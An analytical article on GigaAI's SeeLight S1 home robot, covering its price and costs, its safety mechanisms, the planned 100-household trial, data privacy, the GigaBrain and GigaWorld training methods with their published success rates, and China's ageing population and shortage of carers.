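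GigaAI hopes to save money through larger production runs and more Chinese-made core components. Hubei's humanoid alliance told Wu that sourcing 85% of core components locally was still a goal. In many industries, the cost per unit falls by a fairly steady percentage each time total output doubles. If that percentage were 20%, GigaAI could halve its cost per robot by raising total output from 100 robots to about 860. If it were 10%, the company would have to build more than 9,000. The Longsheng agreement could help if its industrial robots share motors and arms with the S1, but it runs until 2029.

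The target can therefore be met by June 2027 only if costs fall quickly and orders grow. GigaAI's colleagues and partners are more cautious about when ordinary families will own such robots. Shang expects this to take three to five years. Huang Quanzhou, of the innovation center, expects humanoids to appear first in expensive housing developments and care institutions, and to reach ordinary homes only over the next five years and beyond.

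### Buying a robot or paying for help

A family could also spend 100,000 yuan on other kinds of help. That would rent a robot from Weilai Buyuan for 33 months at 3,000 yuan a month, and the family could return the machine if it proved useless. Shenzhen's robot-and-cleaner service also sends a person, who can do whatever the robot can't. The service's price is unconfirmed, but at 74 yuan for a three-hour visit, 100,000 yuan would buy about 1,350 visits, or one a week for 26 years. At 200 yuan a visit, it would cover weekly visits for more than nine years.

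The comparison understates the robot's value in one respect, because a robot at home can work every day. If the S1 lasted five years, a purchase price of 100,000 yuan would come to about 55 yuan a day, plus electricity and repairs. That could be good value for a family that needs an hour or two of housework done daily, if the robot does it well enough that nobody has to redo it, but it would be poor value for a household that mainly wants a thorough weekly clean.

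Families also risk buying too early. A robot bought in 2027 could lose much of its value within a year if the next model is cheaper and more capable, as GigaAI predicts. Leasing would leave that risk with the manufacturer, which knows far more than its customers about its plans.

### What a compliant robot can prevent

Zhu's main safety claim is that the S1 has a "compliant control mechanism" that freezes it immediately when it encounters a child or a pet. In robotics, a compliant arm is one that gives way when something pushes against it. An ordinary factory arm follows its planned path as stiffly as it can, so it pushes harder if someone is in the way. A compliant arm behaves more like a spring. One common method calculates the force from the difference between the planned and actual movement:

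F = K(x₁ − x) + D(v₁ − v)

Here x₁ and v₁ are the planned position and speed of the robot's hand, x and v are the actual ones, K is the stiffness and D is the damping, which resists sudden movements. If K is 500 newtons per metre and a person holds the robot's hand still 2 centimetres short of its planned position, the arm pushes with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. An arm ten times as stiff would push with 100 newtons. A less stiff arm is gentler but worse at lifting a full pan or scrubbing a table.

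Freezing is a separate function and needs a trigger. Sensors in the joints or on the surface can measure contact directly. A robot can also compare each motor's effort with its expected effort and treat a large difference as a collision. Both methods work only after the robot has touched someone. Cameras can trigger a stop earlier, but only if the robot recognises the child in time. In tech360.tv's version, Zhu uses the word "encountering", which could describe either contact detection or a camera-based system.

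Even an early stop takes some distance. The robot travels at full speed until it reacts, and then brakes:

d = vt + v²/2a

A robot moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, needs 45 centimetres to stop. At half that speed it needs about 16 centimetres. GigaAI has not published the real values, so these figures only illustrate why a home robot should slow down well before it reaches a person.

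Freezing does little to prevent several common household accidents. Soup in a pan keeps moving when the robot stops, so a sudden halt can cause the spill it was meant to prevent. A gripper that freezes around a child's fingers keeps holding them unless it is designed to open. A knife can cut with very little force. If the robot stops while cooking, the stove stays on until someone turns it off. An older person may also trip over a motionless robot in a dark corridor, or lean on it for support and fall when it rolls away.

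Lighter arms would reduce some of these dangers because they hit with less energy. Guo Renjie, chief executive of the robot maker Zeroth, said household robots needed small joint modules to keep their weight down, according to tech360.tv. GigaAI hasn't published the weight of the S1 or its arms.

### Safety standards

The most relevant international standard is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that do chores. To meet it, a manufacturer must identify hazards, remove as many as possible through design, add protection against the rest and tell users which risks remain. China adopted the 2014 version as GB/T 36530. The T marks it as recommended, so a manufacturer doesn't have to follow it unless another rule or a contract requires it. General Chinese rules on product, electrical and battery safety also apply to household machines.

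A related document, ISO/TS 15066, gives force limits for robots that work beside people in factories. Researchers based those limits on the pain thresholds of healthy adults, so the limits are a poor guide to what is safe for a toddler or an 85-year-old with brittle bones.

GigaAI may have tested the S1 against some of these standards, but the launch coverage does not name any standard or certificate. Ye Yun told Chen and Liu that the robot "keeps learning through daily use", so its behaviour could change even after a laboratory had certified it. Engineers usually address this problem by keeping the limits on speed and force in a separate controller that the AI model cannot override. The laboratory can then test that controller once, and the manufacturer can update the AI model without changing the controller. Zhu does not say whether the S1 works this way.

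### How GigaAI chooses the households

Zhu told Chen and Liu that GigaAI would choose participants to reflect real households and cover diverse family structures. Wu reported that families with older people, children or pets could apply. People sent more than 2,000 messages of interest for 100 places, or at least 20 for each robot. One message came from a couple, both 75, who struggled with cooking and cleaning and wanted reminders to take their medicine. Another came from a working woman caring for two children and her elderly parents, and a third from the owner of two dogs and two cats.

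Starting in workers' housing makes sense, because the residents are probably younger than average and comfortable with technology. But GigaAI will therefore learn little from the first stage about the people the safety system most needs to protect. The later choice of families will matter just as much, because GigaAI could cover many family structures and still choose 100 large, tidy flats with wide corridors. It had not published rules on the size of the flats or the health of the residents when Chen and Liu wrote in June. The company promised guidance and a way to give feedback, but Chen and Liu mention no insurance and no staff in the home during the first days.

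Even a well-chosen group of 100 homes would be too small to prove that the robot is safe. If none of them had a serious accident, the true rate over a period of the same length could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard statistical rule. If only 25 of the homes included older people, the upper limit for that group would be about 11%. The trial could still reveal common faults and show whether families keep using the robot after the first few weeks, but only if GigaAI reported on every household that took part, including those that returned the robot.

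### Consent and data from the home

The S1 needs to collect a good deal of information about a home to work. According to Wu, it scans the rooms on its first visit to make a three-dimensional map. It then carries its cameras into bedrooms and bathrooms. Ye said that GigaAI would collect data produced during tasks, with users' informed consent, to check functions, find faults and improve the robot. He promised the company would use the data only for product research and optimisation.

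That purpose is broad enough that a recording of someone's kitchen could help train a factory machine without breaking the promise, because GigaAI's products include AI models that also control its industrial robots. The August text says that GigaAI follows the law on data security and personal information. It also says that furniture malls have particular advantages in the variety and security of their data, and that experience there will help the company's world model understand homes. A show kitchen contains nobody's medicine or family photographs, so a company that can learn from one has less need to record real families.

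China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, requires more than a general promise. Consent must be informed and voluntary, and people can withdraw it. Companies need separate consent for sensitive information, which includes health data, biometric data and any data about children under 14. A parent or guardian must consent for those children. Companies may collect only the minimum data needed for their purpose.

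One signature can't easily meet these conditions in a shared home. An adult son or daughter may apply for the robot, while the person it films most is an 80-year-old parent. A parent with dementia may not understand the request. Visitors, cleaners and neighbours' children never signed anything. A free robot also puts some pressure on a family that badly needs help, especially if refusing to share data means giving the robot back. If a family withdraws, GigaAI can delete the recordings, but removing their influence from a model already trained on them is much harder.

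Liu Shaoshan, who directs the embodied AI center at a Shenzhen research institute, gave Gong three principles for home robots. The robots should process images and make decisions inside the home as far as possible, collect only the data the task requires, and protect it with encryption, access controls and audits. The first is the hardest for GigaAI to follow, because its engineers cannot use data that stays in the home to find faults or train the next model. A reasonable compromise would be to keep recordings on the robot and let the family review each one before it leaves the home.

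The published terms also leave out whether GigaAI's staff can see through the cameras live. Many companies have staff control a robot remotely when it gets stuck, and an older person living alone could find that help reassuring. But a stranger could then look into the bathroom, so before they agree, families should know who can connect, when, and how the robot shows that someone is watching.

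## How the robot learns housework and how well it does it

GigaAI has published several papers on the AI models behind its robots, with far more detail than the launch coverage. The papers include success rates for folding laundry, heating food and washing dishes, but GigaAI measured these on machines other than the S1. The evidence for how well the S1 does housework is a demonstration in a furnished flat and the company's descriptions.

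Dou reports that GigaAI developed the S1 and the Maker H01 using GigaBrain, the model that controls the robot, and GigaWorld, a world model that generates scenes for training it. Dou does not say which version of GigaBrain the S1 uses. GigaBrain-0.7 came out in August 2026, three months after the launch, so the S1 probably started with an earlier version. Zhu Zheng, Ye Yun and the S1's project manager, Shang Dengke, co-wrote the GigaBrain-0.7 paper, so the S1 will probably use the new version if it doesn't already.

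### From camera images to movements

GigaBrain is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GigaBrain-0*, describe the first version, which they designed for wheeled robots with two arms. If someone asks such a robot to put a cup in the dishwasher, it works roughly like this:

1. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists take pictures of the scene. The robot also reads its own state, such as the angle of each joint and how far each gripper is open.
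2. A vision-language model, the part of GigaBrain that handles pictures and text, combines the images with the instruction and produces a small goal in words, such as "pick up the cup".
3. A second part, the action expert, produces a short sequence of movements called an action chunk.
4. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new pictures and repeats the process until the cup is in the rack.

The action expert uses a method called flow matching. During training, the software takes a recorded movement a and mixes it with random noise ε:

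a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The result is pure noise when τ is 0 and the recorded movement when τ is 1. The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. To control a robot, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions until it has a smooth movement. This works well when there are several good ways to do something, whereas a simpler network might average a grasp from the left with a grasp from the right and push the hand straight into the cup.

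Repeating the process lets the robot react to changes. If someone moves the cup, the next pictures will show it in the new place. Faster calculations let the robot react sooner, but the fastest design is not always the best. In *GigaBrain-0.7*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of connecting the two parts. The fastest took 0.07 seconds per calculation and never folded a shirt successfully. The version they chose took 0.22 seconds and folded one in 30% of attempts.

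A single set of images can also be misleading, since a partly folded towel may look much the same at two stages of folding. Without memory, GigaBrain-0.7 sometimes kept repeating the same action. When the team gave it a short history of recent images, it stopped repeating the action and carried on with the task.

GigaAI has also built a small version of the first model that can run on a computer inside the robot. It took 0.13 seconds per calculation on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a computer for robots, compared with 1.28 seconds for π0, a model from the US company Physical Intelligence. Both models cleared a table 80% of the time. A household robot with a model like this could do much of its work without sending pictures of the home to a server, though it is unclear whether the S1 works this way.

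### How a world model makes extra training scenes

GigaAI recorded 1,182 hours of robot movements for GigaBrain-0 in a 3,100-square-metre area with industrial, commercial, office, home and laboratory scenes. The innovation center's mock rooms have the same floor area and cover the same five categories, so GigaAI probably made the recordings there.

Recordings like these are expensive and repetitive. A robot that has only folded white shirts on one table may fail with a striped shirt on another. GigaWorld can turn each video into about ten versions with new colours, materials and lighting. It keeps the original depth and outlines, so the recorded arm movements still match the picture.

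GigaWorld can also show the scene from a different camera position, or make a computer simulation look like a real room. Another method starts with videos that people film from their own point of view. The software removes their hands, calculates how a robot arm would reach the same positions and draws the arm into the picture. GigaWorld can also generate a new video from a single image and a written instruction. Another model then estimates the movements that would produce that video.

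Ye and colleagues tested the first of these methods on laundry. They trained GigaBrain-0 with 50 real recordings of a robot folding white garments, plus generated versions in other colours and textures. The robot then had to fold ten different garments five times each. It succeeded nearly 70% of the time when half of the training examples were generated, and more than 80% of the time when at least 75% were. With only the real recordings, it did badly on garments that looked different from the recorded ones.

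Two similar tests involved clearing a table. In one, the robot tried ten arrangements of bowls five times each and succeeded more than 90% of the time once simulated scenes made up three quarters of the training examples. In the other, the team moved the camera to nine positions, and the robot made five attempts with each. Its success rate exceeded 80% when 90% of the training examples were generated.

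These are good results for such small sets of real recordings. The tests changed how things looked or where they were, but homes also vary in ways that are harder to generate, such as how a wet sheet stretches or how firmly a drawer sticks. Generated videos can also contain impossible events, so GigaWorld scores each one and rejects the worst. *GigaWorld-0* (2025) presents the model as a source of training data and describes a more ambitious use, letting robots practise inside the generated world, as future work.

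GigaAI has since relied less on generated data. A world model produced more than 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 hours of training data for GigaBrain-0.5, an early 2026 version. For GigaBrain-0.7, generated data made up about 4,150 of 37,250 hours, or 11%, while more than 20,500 hours came from real robots. The company may have found real recordings more useful, or it may have had more robots by then. Either way, the change helps explain why GigaAI values the center's trainers and wants to put robots in homes.

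The recordings are also much shorter than a chore. Maker H01 robots contributed 866,864 recordings totalling very roughly 9,000 hours, an average of under 40 seconds each. The model has to learn how to combine these pieces into a whole chore.

### Learning from predicted outcomes and corrections

A robot that only copies recordings has trouble when something goes wrong. If it grips a shirt slightly too far from the corner, the shirt ends up in a position that no trainer recorded, so the next movement is likely to be worse. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this problem by using the world model to judge the robot's progress.

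The world model predicts both what the cameras will show next and a value, which is higher the closer the robot is to finishing the task. The system learns these values from past attempts, each of which loses one point for every step and many more if it fails. In one laundry test, the value fell when a green garment got in the way and rose again after the robot moved it aside.

The team used these values to label each action according to whether it improved the robot's prospects. GigaBrain-0.7 uses a simple version of the rule:

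A = 1 if V(later) − V(now) > 0, and otherwise A = 0

V is the estimated progress towards completing the current step. The model trains on good and bad actions with their labels. When it controls a robot, it always receives the label A = 1, so it tends to produce the kind of movement that led to progress in the past.

The robot also attempts the task by itself, and an operator takes over when it gets into difficulty. The team then trains the model on the whole attempt, including the correction, and repeats the cycle with the improved version. Wang and colleagues report nearly perfect success at packing boxes, making espresso and folding laundry. On the first two tasks, the new method beat a similar one without predicted images by about 30 percentage points. The team supports its claim of reliability partly with videos, which are weaker evidence than a count of all the attempts.

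In the later tests of GigaBrain-0.7, predictions helped more with some tasks than others. A two-armed tabletop robot never succeeded in wrapping a gift without them, but did so 80% of the time with them. It folded clothes successfully every time either way, but its average time fell from 107 to 75 seconds with predictions. On the Maker H01, the success rate for sorting cubes rose only from 40% to 55%.

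Corrections had a larger effect. The H01 installed a bearing in 20% of attempts after ordinary training, 60% after learning from its own past attempts and 100% after further practice with human help. Over the same stages, another robot's success rate at threading and tightening a cable tie rose from 0% to 40% to 100%. Both tasks are difficult, but each is a single job in a fixed workplace. To improve a household robot in the same way, someone would have to watch it work in a family's kitchen and take over when it failed.

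### Results by robot

| Model | Robot | Task | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaBrain-0 | Probably AgiBot G1 | Folding ten different garments | 50 | Above 80% at best |
| GigaBrain-0.1 | Four types of robot arm | 30 RoboChallenge tasks | Not given | 51.67% |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | Maker H01 | Familiar tasks, no task-specific training | Usually 10–20 per setting | 58.3% |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | Maker H01 | Unfamiliar tasks, no task-specific training | Usually 10–20 per setting | 13.3% |
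| GigaBrain-0.7 | Maker H01 | Seven tasks after training on each | Usually 10–20 per setting | 74.1% |
| Not specified | SeeLight S1 | Breakfast and laundry | One reported demonstration | None published |

The H01 results are the most relevant to the S1. The two robots look very similar, but Dou treats them as separate products, and the S1 is not among the 16 types of robot that provided training data for GigaBrain-0.7. Even if the arms are identical, the S1 may differ in its cameras, grippers or software.

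After training on each task, the H01 succeeded in 100% of attempts at clearing and washing dishes, 92% at putting household items away and 85% at preparing and heating food, but only 46% at sweeping up rice and 42% at sorting cubes. A perfect score in so few attempts proves little, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 attempts without a failure, or 26% after 10. Ye and colleagues report no H01 results for making a bed, cleaning a toilet or frying eggs, tasks that appear in accounts of the S1's promotional film.

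GigaBrain-0.7's lead over other models depends heavily on the robot. On the H01 it averaged 74%, against 45% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. On AgileX PiPER arms, which many laboratories use, the gap was much smaller, 85% to 77%. One would expect a larger lead on the H01, because GigaBrain-0.7 had already learned from thousands of hours of H01 recordings. The comparison leaves out π0.7, a newer Physical Intelligence model that the paper discusses, though GigaAI may not have had access to it.

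RoboChallenge is a more independent check because it runs its tests on its own robots. GigaBrain-0.1, which GigaAI had trained for the 30 tasks, led the ranking on 9 February 2026 with an average success rate of 51.67%, ahead of π0.5 at 42.67%. The later and larger GigaBrain-0.7 succeeded in only a third of the tasks on EBench, a simulated test that includes moving around and completing long jobs.

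The largest difference in the table is between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The H01's success rate fell from 58% to 13% on tasks with new objects, surroundings or combinations of steps, when it had no extra training. Every home is unfamiliar to the robot at first, so this result is more worrying for a home trial than a low score at sorting cubes.

### Why long chores are hard

Doing the laundry involves many small steps, including opening the machine, picking up each garment, closing the door and pressing the right button. If a chore has 20 steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and the robot can't recover from a mistake, it completes the chore with probability p²⁰. That is about 67% when p is 98% and about 36% when p is 95%.

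A robot that attempted one such chore a day would fail about 10 times a month if it succeeded at 98% of individual steps, and about 19 times if it succeeded at 95%. To finish 95% of its chores without recovering from failed steps, it would need to succeed at 99.7% of steps.

Recovery changes the result considerably. Suppose the robot notices and can undo a share r of its failed steps, and then tries each of those steps once more. Its chance of getting through a step becomes:

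q = p + (1 − p)rp

| Success at each attempt | No recovery | Half of failures recoverable | All failures recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 81% | 99% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |

A robot that makes more mistakes but can fix all of them is therefore more reliable than a careful one that can fix only half. It would also lose little time, since it needs only about one extra attempt per chore if each step succeeds 95% of the time. This is a good reason for GigaAI to put so much effort into predicting progress and recording corrections. In one GigaBrain-0.7 test, the lid of a box fell and the model's estimate of its progress dropped, then rose again once the robot had picked up the lid.

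However, some mistakes can't be undone, such as dropping an egg. The robot may also fail to notice a mistake, for example when it presses the start button too lightly and leaves wet clothes in a machine that never ran. A second attempt is also less likely to work if the cause of the first failure is still there, so a robot that couldn't grip a thin silk scarf will probably fail again. The recovery figures in the table are therefore optimistic.

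If the H01's food preparation task had ten steps, its published success rate of 85% would mean that it completed each step about 98.4% of the time, including times when it recovered from a mistake. At the same per-step rate, it would complete a 40-step job, such as cooking a meal and cleaning up afterwards, only about half the time.

### The breakfast demonstration

The best public evidence about the S1 itself comes from the model apartment in Wuhan in June 2026. Shen and Du report that, when asked aloud for breakfast, the S1 fetched bread, microwaved some fried chicken and served everything in less than eight minutes. It also cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher. A second S1 took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe.

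Most adults could prepare the same breakfast faster, but speed matters less if they can shower or get dressed while the robot works. The meal was much simpler than the tomatoes and eggs the robot cooks in the company's film. Shen and Du do not report how many times the robots had tried the chores before, or how often they failed.

The robots learned to do the chores in less than a month of on-site training. That is quick for learning a new skill, but it would be slow if every new home required it. Even a week of training for each of 100 families would take one trainer about two years. Later homes would presumably take less time because the robot could use data from earlier ones, but GigaAI has not published how long its robot needs to adapt to a second flat.

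Chen and Liu quote Ye Yun as saying that the S1 keeps working until it finishes, even when someone deliberately disrupts it. The training method makes this plausible for small disturbances, such as moving a cup. There is no published test in which people disrupt the S1 a fixed number of times and count how often it finishes.

Shen and Du cite media reports in which people who tried robot housekeeping services described robots taking more than five minutes to tidy four books and over ten minutes to fold one piece of clothing. Some robots also spilled water when trying to pick up a mug. These complaints are about household robots generally, and Shen and Du do not attribute them to the S1.

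These figures still suggest that laboratory results may be far from everyday use. At ten minutes per garment, a load of 15 would take two and a half hours. At 75 seconds per garment, the time the PiPER arms needed in GigaAI's own tests, it would take about 19 minutes. Some families would accept even the slower speed if the robot could fold at night, quietly and without supervision.

### Whether people controlled the robots remotely

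A household robot can look the same in a demonstration whether it acts by itself or a person controls it from another room. Shen and Du do not mention teleoperation. Zhu told them that the S1 was not following "pre-written scripts" and that it could interpret a request, plan the steps and carry them out. Ye told Chen and Liu that it completes housework independently. Both are in effect claiming that the robot works autonomously, but Zhu's denial of scripts doesn't rule out occasional help from an operator.

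GigaAI uses teleoperation in training. The *GigaBrain-0.7* demonstration page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, compares the model's predictions with movements a human operator made while controlling a robot. Using teleoperation in training is normal and doesn't show that anyone controlled the S1 at breakfast.

The S1 probably did most of the work by itself. GigaAI's tests show that a similar robot can heat food and clear dishes after training for those tasks, so the company had little need to fake it. It is harder to say whether someone stepped in when a robot got stuck. An uncut video would help, as would a count of how many times per hour a person took over. That count would be especially useful in the home trial, because a robot that needs help every ten minutes requires almost as much labour as it saves.

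eWeek contrasts Chinese companies' pursuit of full autonomy with Gatsby, a San Francisco start-up whose staff take over remotely for difficult tasks. Gatsby's approach could make a robot useful sooner, since a person can deal with the steps that would otherwise ruin a long chore. It also adds a wage bill and the privacy problems of remote access.

### Expert doubts and newer results

Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, relates the problem to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find everyday physical tasks harder than games or mathematics. Li told the Chinese magazine Vista, in remarks that Shen and Du cite, that many apparently simple chores were among the hardest for robots to take over. He said robots also struggled with judgement, understanding and reasoning.

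GigaAI's own results partly support Li. On 13 tests of how well a model understands physical scenes from pictures, GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 0.46 out of 1, the best of the six models compared. It did worse on questions such as where to grasp an object or put it down, averaging 0.37. This may be partly because its planning model is small. It has about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots, because a robot can't wait long for its next movement.

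Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the robot maker Unitree, has said that home use has "significant potential" but remains "challenging" for now, according to eWeek, which cites Fast Company. His caution is more convincing because he sells humanoid robots and would benefit from public enthusiasm.

Mark Rolston, a technology designer, was much harsher about household humanoids in the same coverage, calling them little more than something for rich people to show off. He predicted, "It won't get anything done." The S1 has heated food and folded clothes, so this is literally wrong. Rolston may still be right about value for money if owners spend as much time preparing for the robot and correcting it as they save.

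Zhu agrees with the sceptics that housework is difficult for robots. He told Shen and Du that dancing robots mainly need a "cerebellum" to control movement, which they can train largely in simulation. He said household robots also need a "brain" that understands a changing home and plans what to do in it. He wants to put unfinished robots into real homes because laboratories are too orderly to teach them this. The fall from 58% to 13% on unfamiliar tasks supports his view of the problem. It also means the first families would be helping to develop the product and could expect many failures.

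Other companies are collecting household data for the same reason. eWeek reports that the Shenzhen company OneRobotics has announced a 45 million yuan project in which its robots will gather data in kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms and on balconies.

A newer result suggests that robots may eventually need much less training in each home. By September 2026 the US company Skild AI had a model that could attempt an unfamiliar task after seeing one video of a person doing it, according to NVIDIA, whose technology Skild uses. The model is also called S1 but is unrelated to SeeLight's. It can make pancakes, brew coffee and pot plants, tasks that involve dozens of steps and last up to ten minutes, and it can recover from errors. In one test, the team went from recording the video to having a robot do the job in 11 minutes.

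NVIDIA's 11 minutes is much shorter than the up to a month of training in the Wuhan flat, but the two figures measure different things. GigaAI's robots learned several chores and had to move around an apartment, whereas a robot can pot a plant at a single worktop. The 11 minutes is also the time for one example, not a success rate. If the method works reliably in ordinary homes, a family could film how it likes its towels folded, and GigaAI's large collection of recordings would be less of an advantage.

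Some Chinese companies are starting with easier tasks than housework. Qiyuan Robotics is preparing to deliver the Q1, a companionship and entertainment robot that is 88 centimetres tall and weighs 15 kilograms, according to China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026). Its small size should make it safer around children and older people, but it couldn't do most of the S1's work because a robot that short can't easily reach a kitchen counter or hang up a shirt.

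## Ageing as a reason for home robots

Huang Quanzhou of the innovation center has made the ageing argument more clearly than anyone at GigaAI. He told Chen and Liu that a rapidly ageing society and a growing number of two-earner households had produced "strong demand for home companionship and routine housekeeping services". The argument justifies a home robot only if older people's need for help is growing, carers are scarce, the robot can do the work, and the people who need it can pay.

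The need for elder care is growing, and carers are scarce, partly because too little money reaches them. The S1 might help fairly healthy older people with housework. But GigaAI hasn't shown it doing the personal care that the frailest people need, and most rural pensioners could not afford one.

### Who makes the argument

Huang was describing a market as well as a social problem, and he predicted that robots would enter ordinary homes like refrigerators and washing machines. His point about two-earner households doesn't depend on ageing, because a couple in their thirties who both work late may want a robot even if their parents are healthy and live elsewhere.

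Zhu Zheng includes older people in his plans but does not present ageing as the reason for the robot. He told Shen and Du that the trials would cover homes with "elderly residents, children and varying domestic needs" so that GigaAI could test and refine the robot. eWeek and tech360.tv reported his plan as a trial focused on families with older people, children or pets. Both descriptions include older people among several things that make a home difficult for a robot. When Zhu described his ultimate goal to Chen and Liu, he spoke of bringing robots into thousands of households and giving people "tangible social value", which could apply to any age group.

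Shang Dengke, the S1's project manager, calls the robot a family partner. He attributes the growing demand for products for children, older people and pets to rising living standards, according to People's Daily Online's Japanese edition (2026). In June the robot was learning to feed goldfish, arrange flowers and put away toys. GigaAI next planned to teach it to read picture books aloud, keep people company and clean up after pets. Of these skills, only companionship has much to do with old age. These choices are better evidence of GigaAI's priorities than a slogan, because each step of a chore takes thousands of rounds of training and adjustment.

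The argument also predates the S1. Zuo's *China wants humanoid robots to automate aged care* described a Shanghai start-up whose chief executive saw the company's future mainly in older people's homes. Industry insiders told Zuo that humanoids could help fill gaps in elderly care and make up for a shrinking workforce. The article also linked the boom in such companies to China's trade and technology rivalry with the United States. GigaAI's partners could therefore use a familiar justification, whatever first led the company to build a home robot.

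### More older people, but not all of them need care

China had 323.38 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, 23.0% of the population, according to the Ministry of Civil Affairs' *2025年度国家老龄事业发展公报*. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 321.22 million for two months earlier.

The number of people aged 60 or over rose by 13.07 million in a single year, but the immediate need for care is smaller than that increase suggests. About three quarters of the increase came from people aged 60 to 64, while the number aged 65 or over rose by only 3.42 million. Most people aged 60 to 64 are fairly healthy and still play an important part in the economy, according to 王 (2026), who heads population statistics at the bureau. Many look after grandchildren or their own parents, so for now they add to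 the supply of care.

The number of older people who cannot look after themselves is a better measure. It was nearly 35 million at the end of 2024 and should reach 46 million by 2035, according to *ROBOTICS, AI INNOVATIONS PUT ELDERLY CARE ON FAST TRACK* (Zhou, Guo and Chen, 2025). That is an increase of almost a third, or about 2.5% a year. The 2024 figure also means that nearly nine in ten people over 60 can manage their own basic care, though many may still struggle with heavy housework.

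Families are also getting smaller, with an average of 2.52 people per household. In a 2021 national survey, 14.2% of older people lived alone and another 45.5% lived only with a spouse. If the share living alone has not changed, it now amounts to about 46 million older people.

Over the next two decades, the one-child policy will affect care for older people more than today's low birth rate will. People who are 60 now mostly had their children around 1990, when the policy was in force, and they will reach 80 in the mid-2040s, often with only one child to help them. China recorded 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, but the low number of births doesn't increase the need for care today, because children born in 2025 would rarely look after a parent before the 2050s. The ageing of one-child parents is a good reason to start developing care technology early, but it doesn't show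 that a robot for sale in 2027 is the right technology.

### Hubei's older population

Hubei's population is somewhat older than China's. In the 2020 census, 20.4% of its people were 60 or over, compared with 18.7% nationally. Wuhan was younger than both, at 17.2%, because students and workers move there from the rest of the province.

Recent provincial figures for births and for older people living alone are harder to find. CGTN's *Hubei sees local baby boom through family support policies* (2026) reported that births in the town of Pengshi rose by 24% in 2025 after local authorities introduced birth rewards, childcare allowances and housing vouchers. It described such a rise as rare in the province, which suggests that births were flat or falling in most other parts of Hubei.

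Hubei's births have fallen, but it was one of 11 regions whose population grew over the three years covered by the latest statistical yearbook, according to Guo (2025). It was not among the seven regions that reported growth for 2025 in Yicai's *Guangdong Tops China for Population Growth in 2025*. When a province's population grows while its births fall, the usual explanation is that people are moving in or returning. These migrants tend to settle in large cities, so smaller towns can still lose the adult children who would otherwise help their parents.

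The S1's trial is in Optics Valley, which has universities, technology companies and housing for young employees, so it is one of the places in Hubei where the ageing argument is weakest. Starting there is practical because engineers can reach a broken robot in minutes, but the results may have little bearing on how well the robot would serve an 80-year-old in a county town two hours away.

### Too few carers, or too little money for care

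China had 1.395 million elderly-care workers at the end of 2025, about 685,000 in residential institutions and 710,000 in community services, according to the Ministry of Civil Affairs. That is one worker for every 25 people who cannot look after themselves.

A rough calculation suggests that families must be providing most of the help. If each of those 35 million people needed two hours of help a day, they would need 70 million hours in total. If all 1.395 million workers gave direct care for 40 hours a week, they would provide an average of 8 million hours a day, or about 11% of the total. The true share is probably lower because the workforce includes managers and cooks.

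The care workforce is growing, but figures for how fast conflict. Porylo's *China Elderly Care Double-Digit Growth In 2025* reports that a ministry spokesperson said in January 2026 that care institutions had 722,000 employees, 12.2% more than a year earlier. The ministry's later bulletin lists 685,000. If the January figure was provisional and the ministry has not revised the previous year's total, the increase was about 6%. Both rates are faster than the projected growth in the number of people who need care.

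So people will take these jobs when someone pays for them, but much of the need for care never becomes a paid job. Feng Runhuan and Xu Tongcan (2026) argue in *银发无界*, a Tsinghua University report that received company funding, that a mismatch between supply and demand leaves much of this need within families, who cannot easily buy a service to meet it. They also point out that China aged before it became rich, and that rural residents are less able to pay than urban residents.

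Long-term care insurance, a form of social insurance that China began piloting in 2016, is meant to solve this problem. About 309 million people were enrolled at the end of 2025, but only 1.93 million received benefits that year. Even if all of them were older people, they would make up less than 6% of the 35 million. The insurance spent 18.6 billion yuan, or roughly 800 yuan a month for each recipient. At an assumed 40 yuan an hour, that would pay for 20 hours of help a month, or about 40 minutes a day.

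The insurance also took in 37 billion yuan, twice what it spent. The surplus could have paid for about 305,000 more carers at a total cost of 60,000 yuan a year each, increasing the workforce by more than a fifth. The insurance was right to keep some of that money, because more members will claim as they age. But with a surplus that large, strict eligibility rules must explain part of the shortage.

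On 25 March 2026 the Party and the State Council issued guidelines to extend long-term care insurance nationwide. The insurance will provide basic care and related medical services, or money to pay for them, according to Xinhua's *China to establish nationwide long-term care insurance system* (2026). Contributions will be about 0.3%, and urban and rural members will share one pool, according to a commentary in Hunan Daily (2026). If the number of carers rises quickly as the insurance expands, that will be good evidence that money was the main obstacle.

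Higher pay may still not attract enough carers. Care work involves heavy lifting and night shifts, and as the working-age population shrinks, care homes will compete with other employers for fewer workers. These problems are a better argument for machines that make the job easier than for machines that replace carers.

### What the S1 could do for a couple of 75

People often lose the ability to do household tasks, such as cooking, cleaning, shopping and managing medicines, before they need help with personal care.

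The 75-year-old couple who wrote to GigaAI seem to be at that stage. They lived without help and wanted a robot to chat with them, do the chores and remind them to take their medicine.

| Task | Did the couple ask for it? | Evidence that the S1 can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Heating food | Yes, as part of cooking | Reporters saw a demonstration |
| Cooking from raw ingredients | Yes | Promotional film |
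| Clearing the table and loading the dishwasher | Yes, as part of cleaning | Reporters saw a demonstration |
| Cleaning the bathroom | Yes, as part of cleaning | Promotional film |
| Folding laundry | Perhaps, as one of the chores | Reporters saw a demonstration |
| Medicine reminders | Yes | None, though the software would be simple |
| Conversation | Yes | A brief claim in the launch coverage |
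| Shopping | No | None |
| Bathing, dressing, toileting, eating and getting out of bed | No | None |

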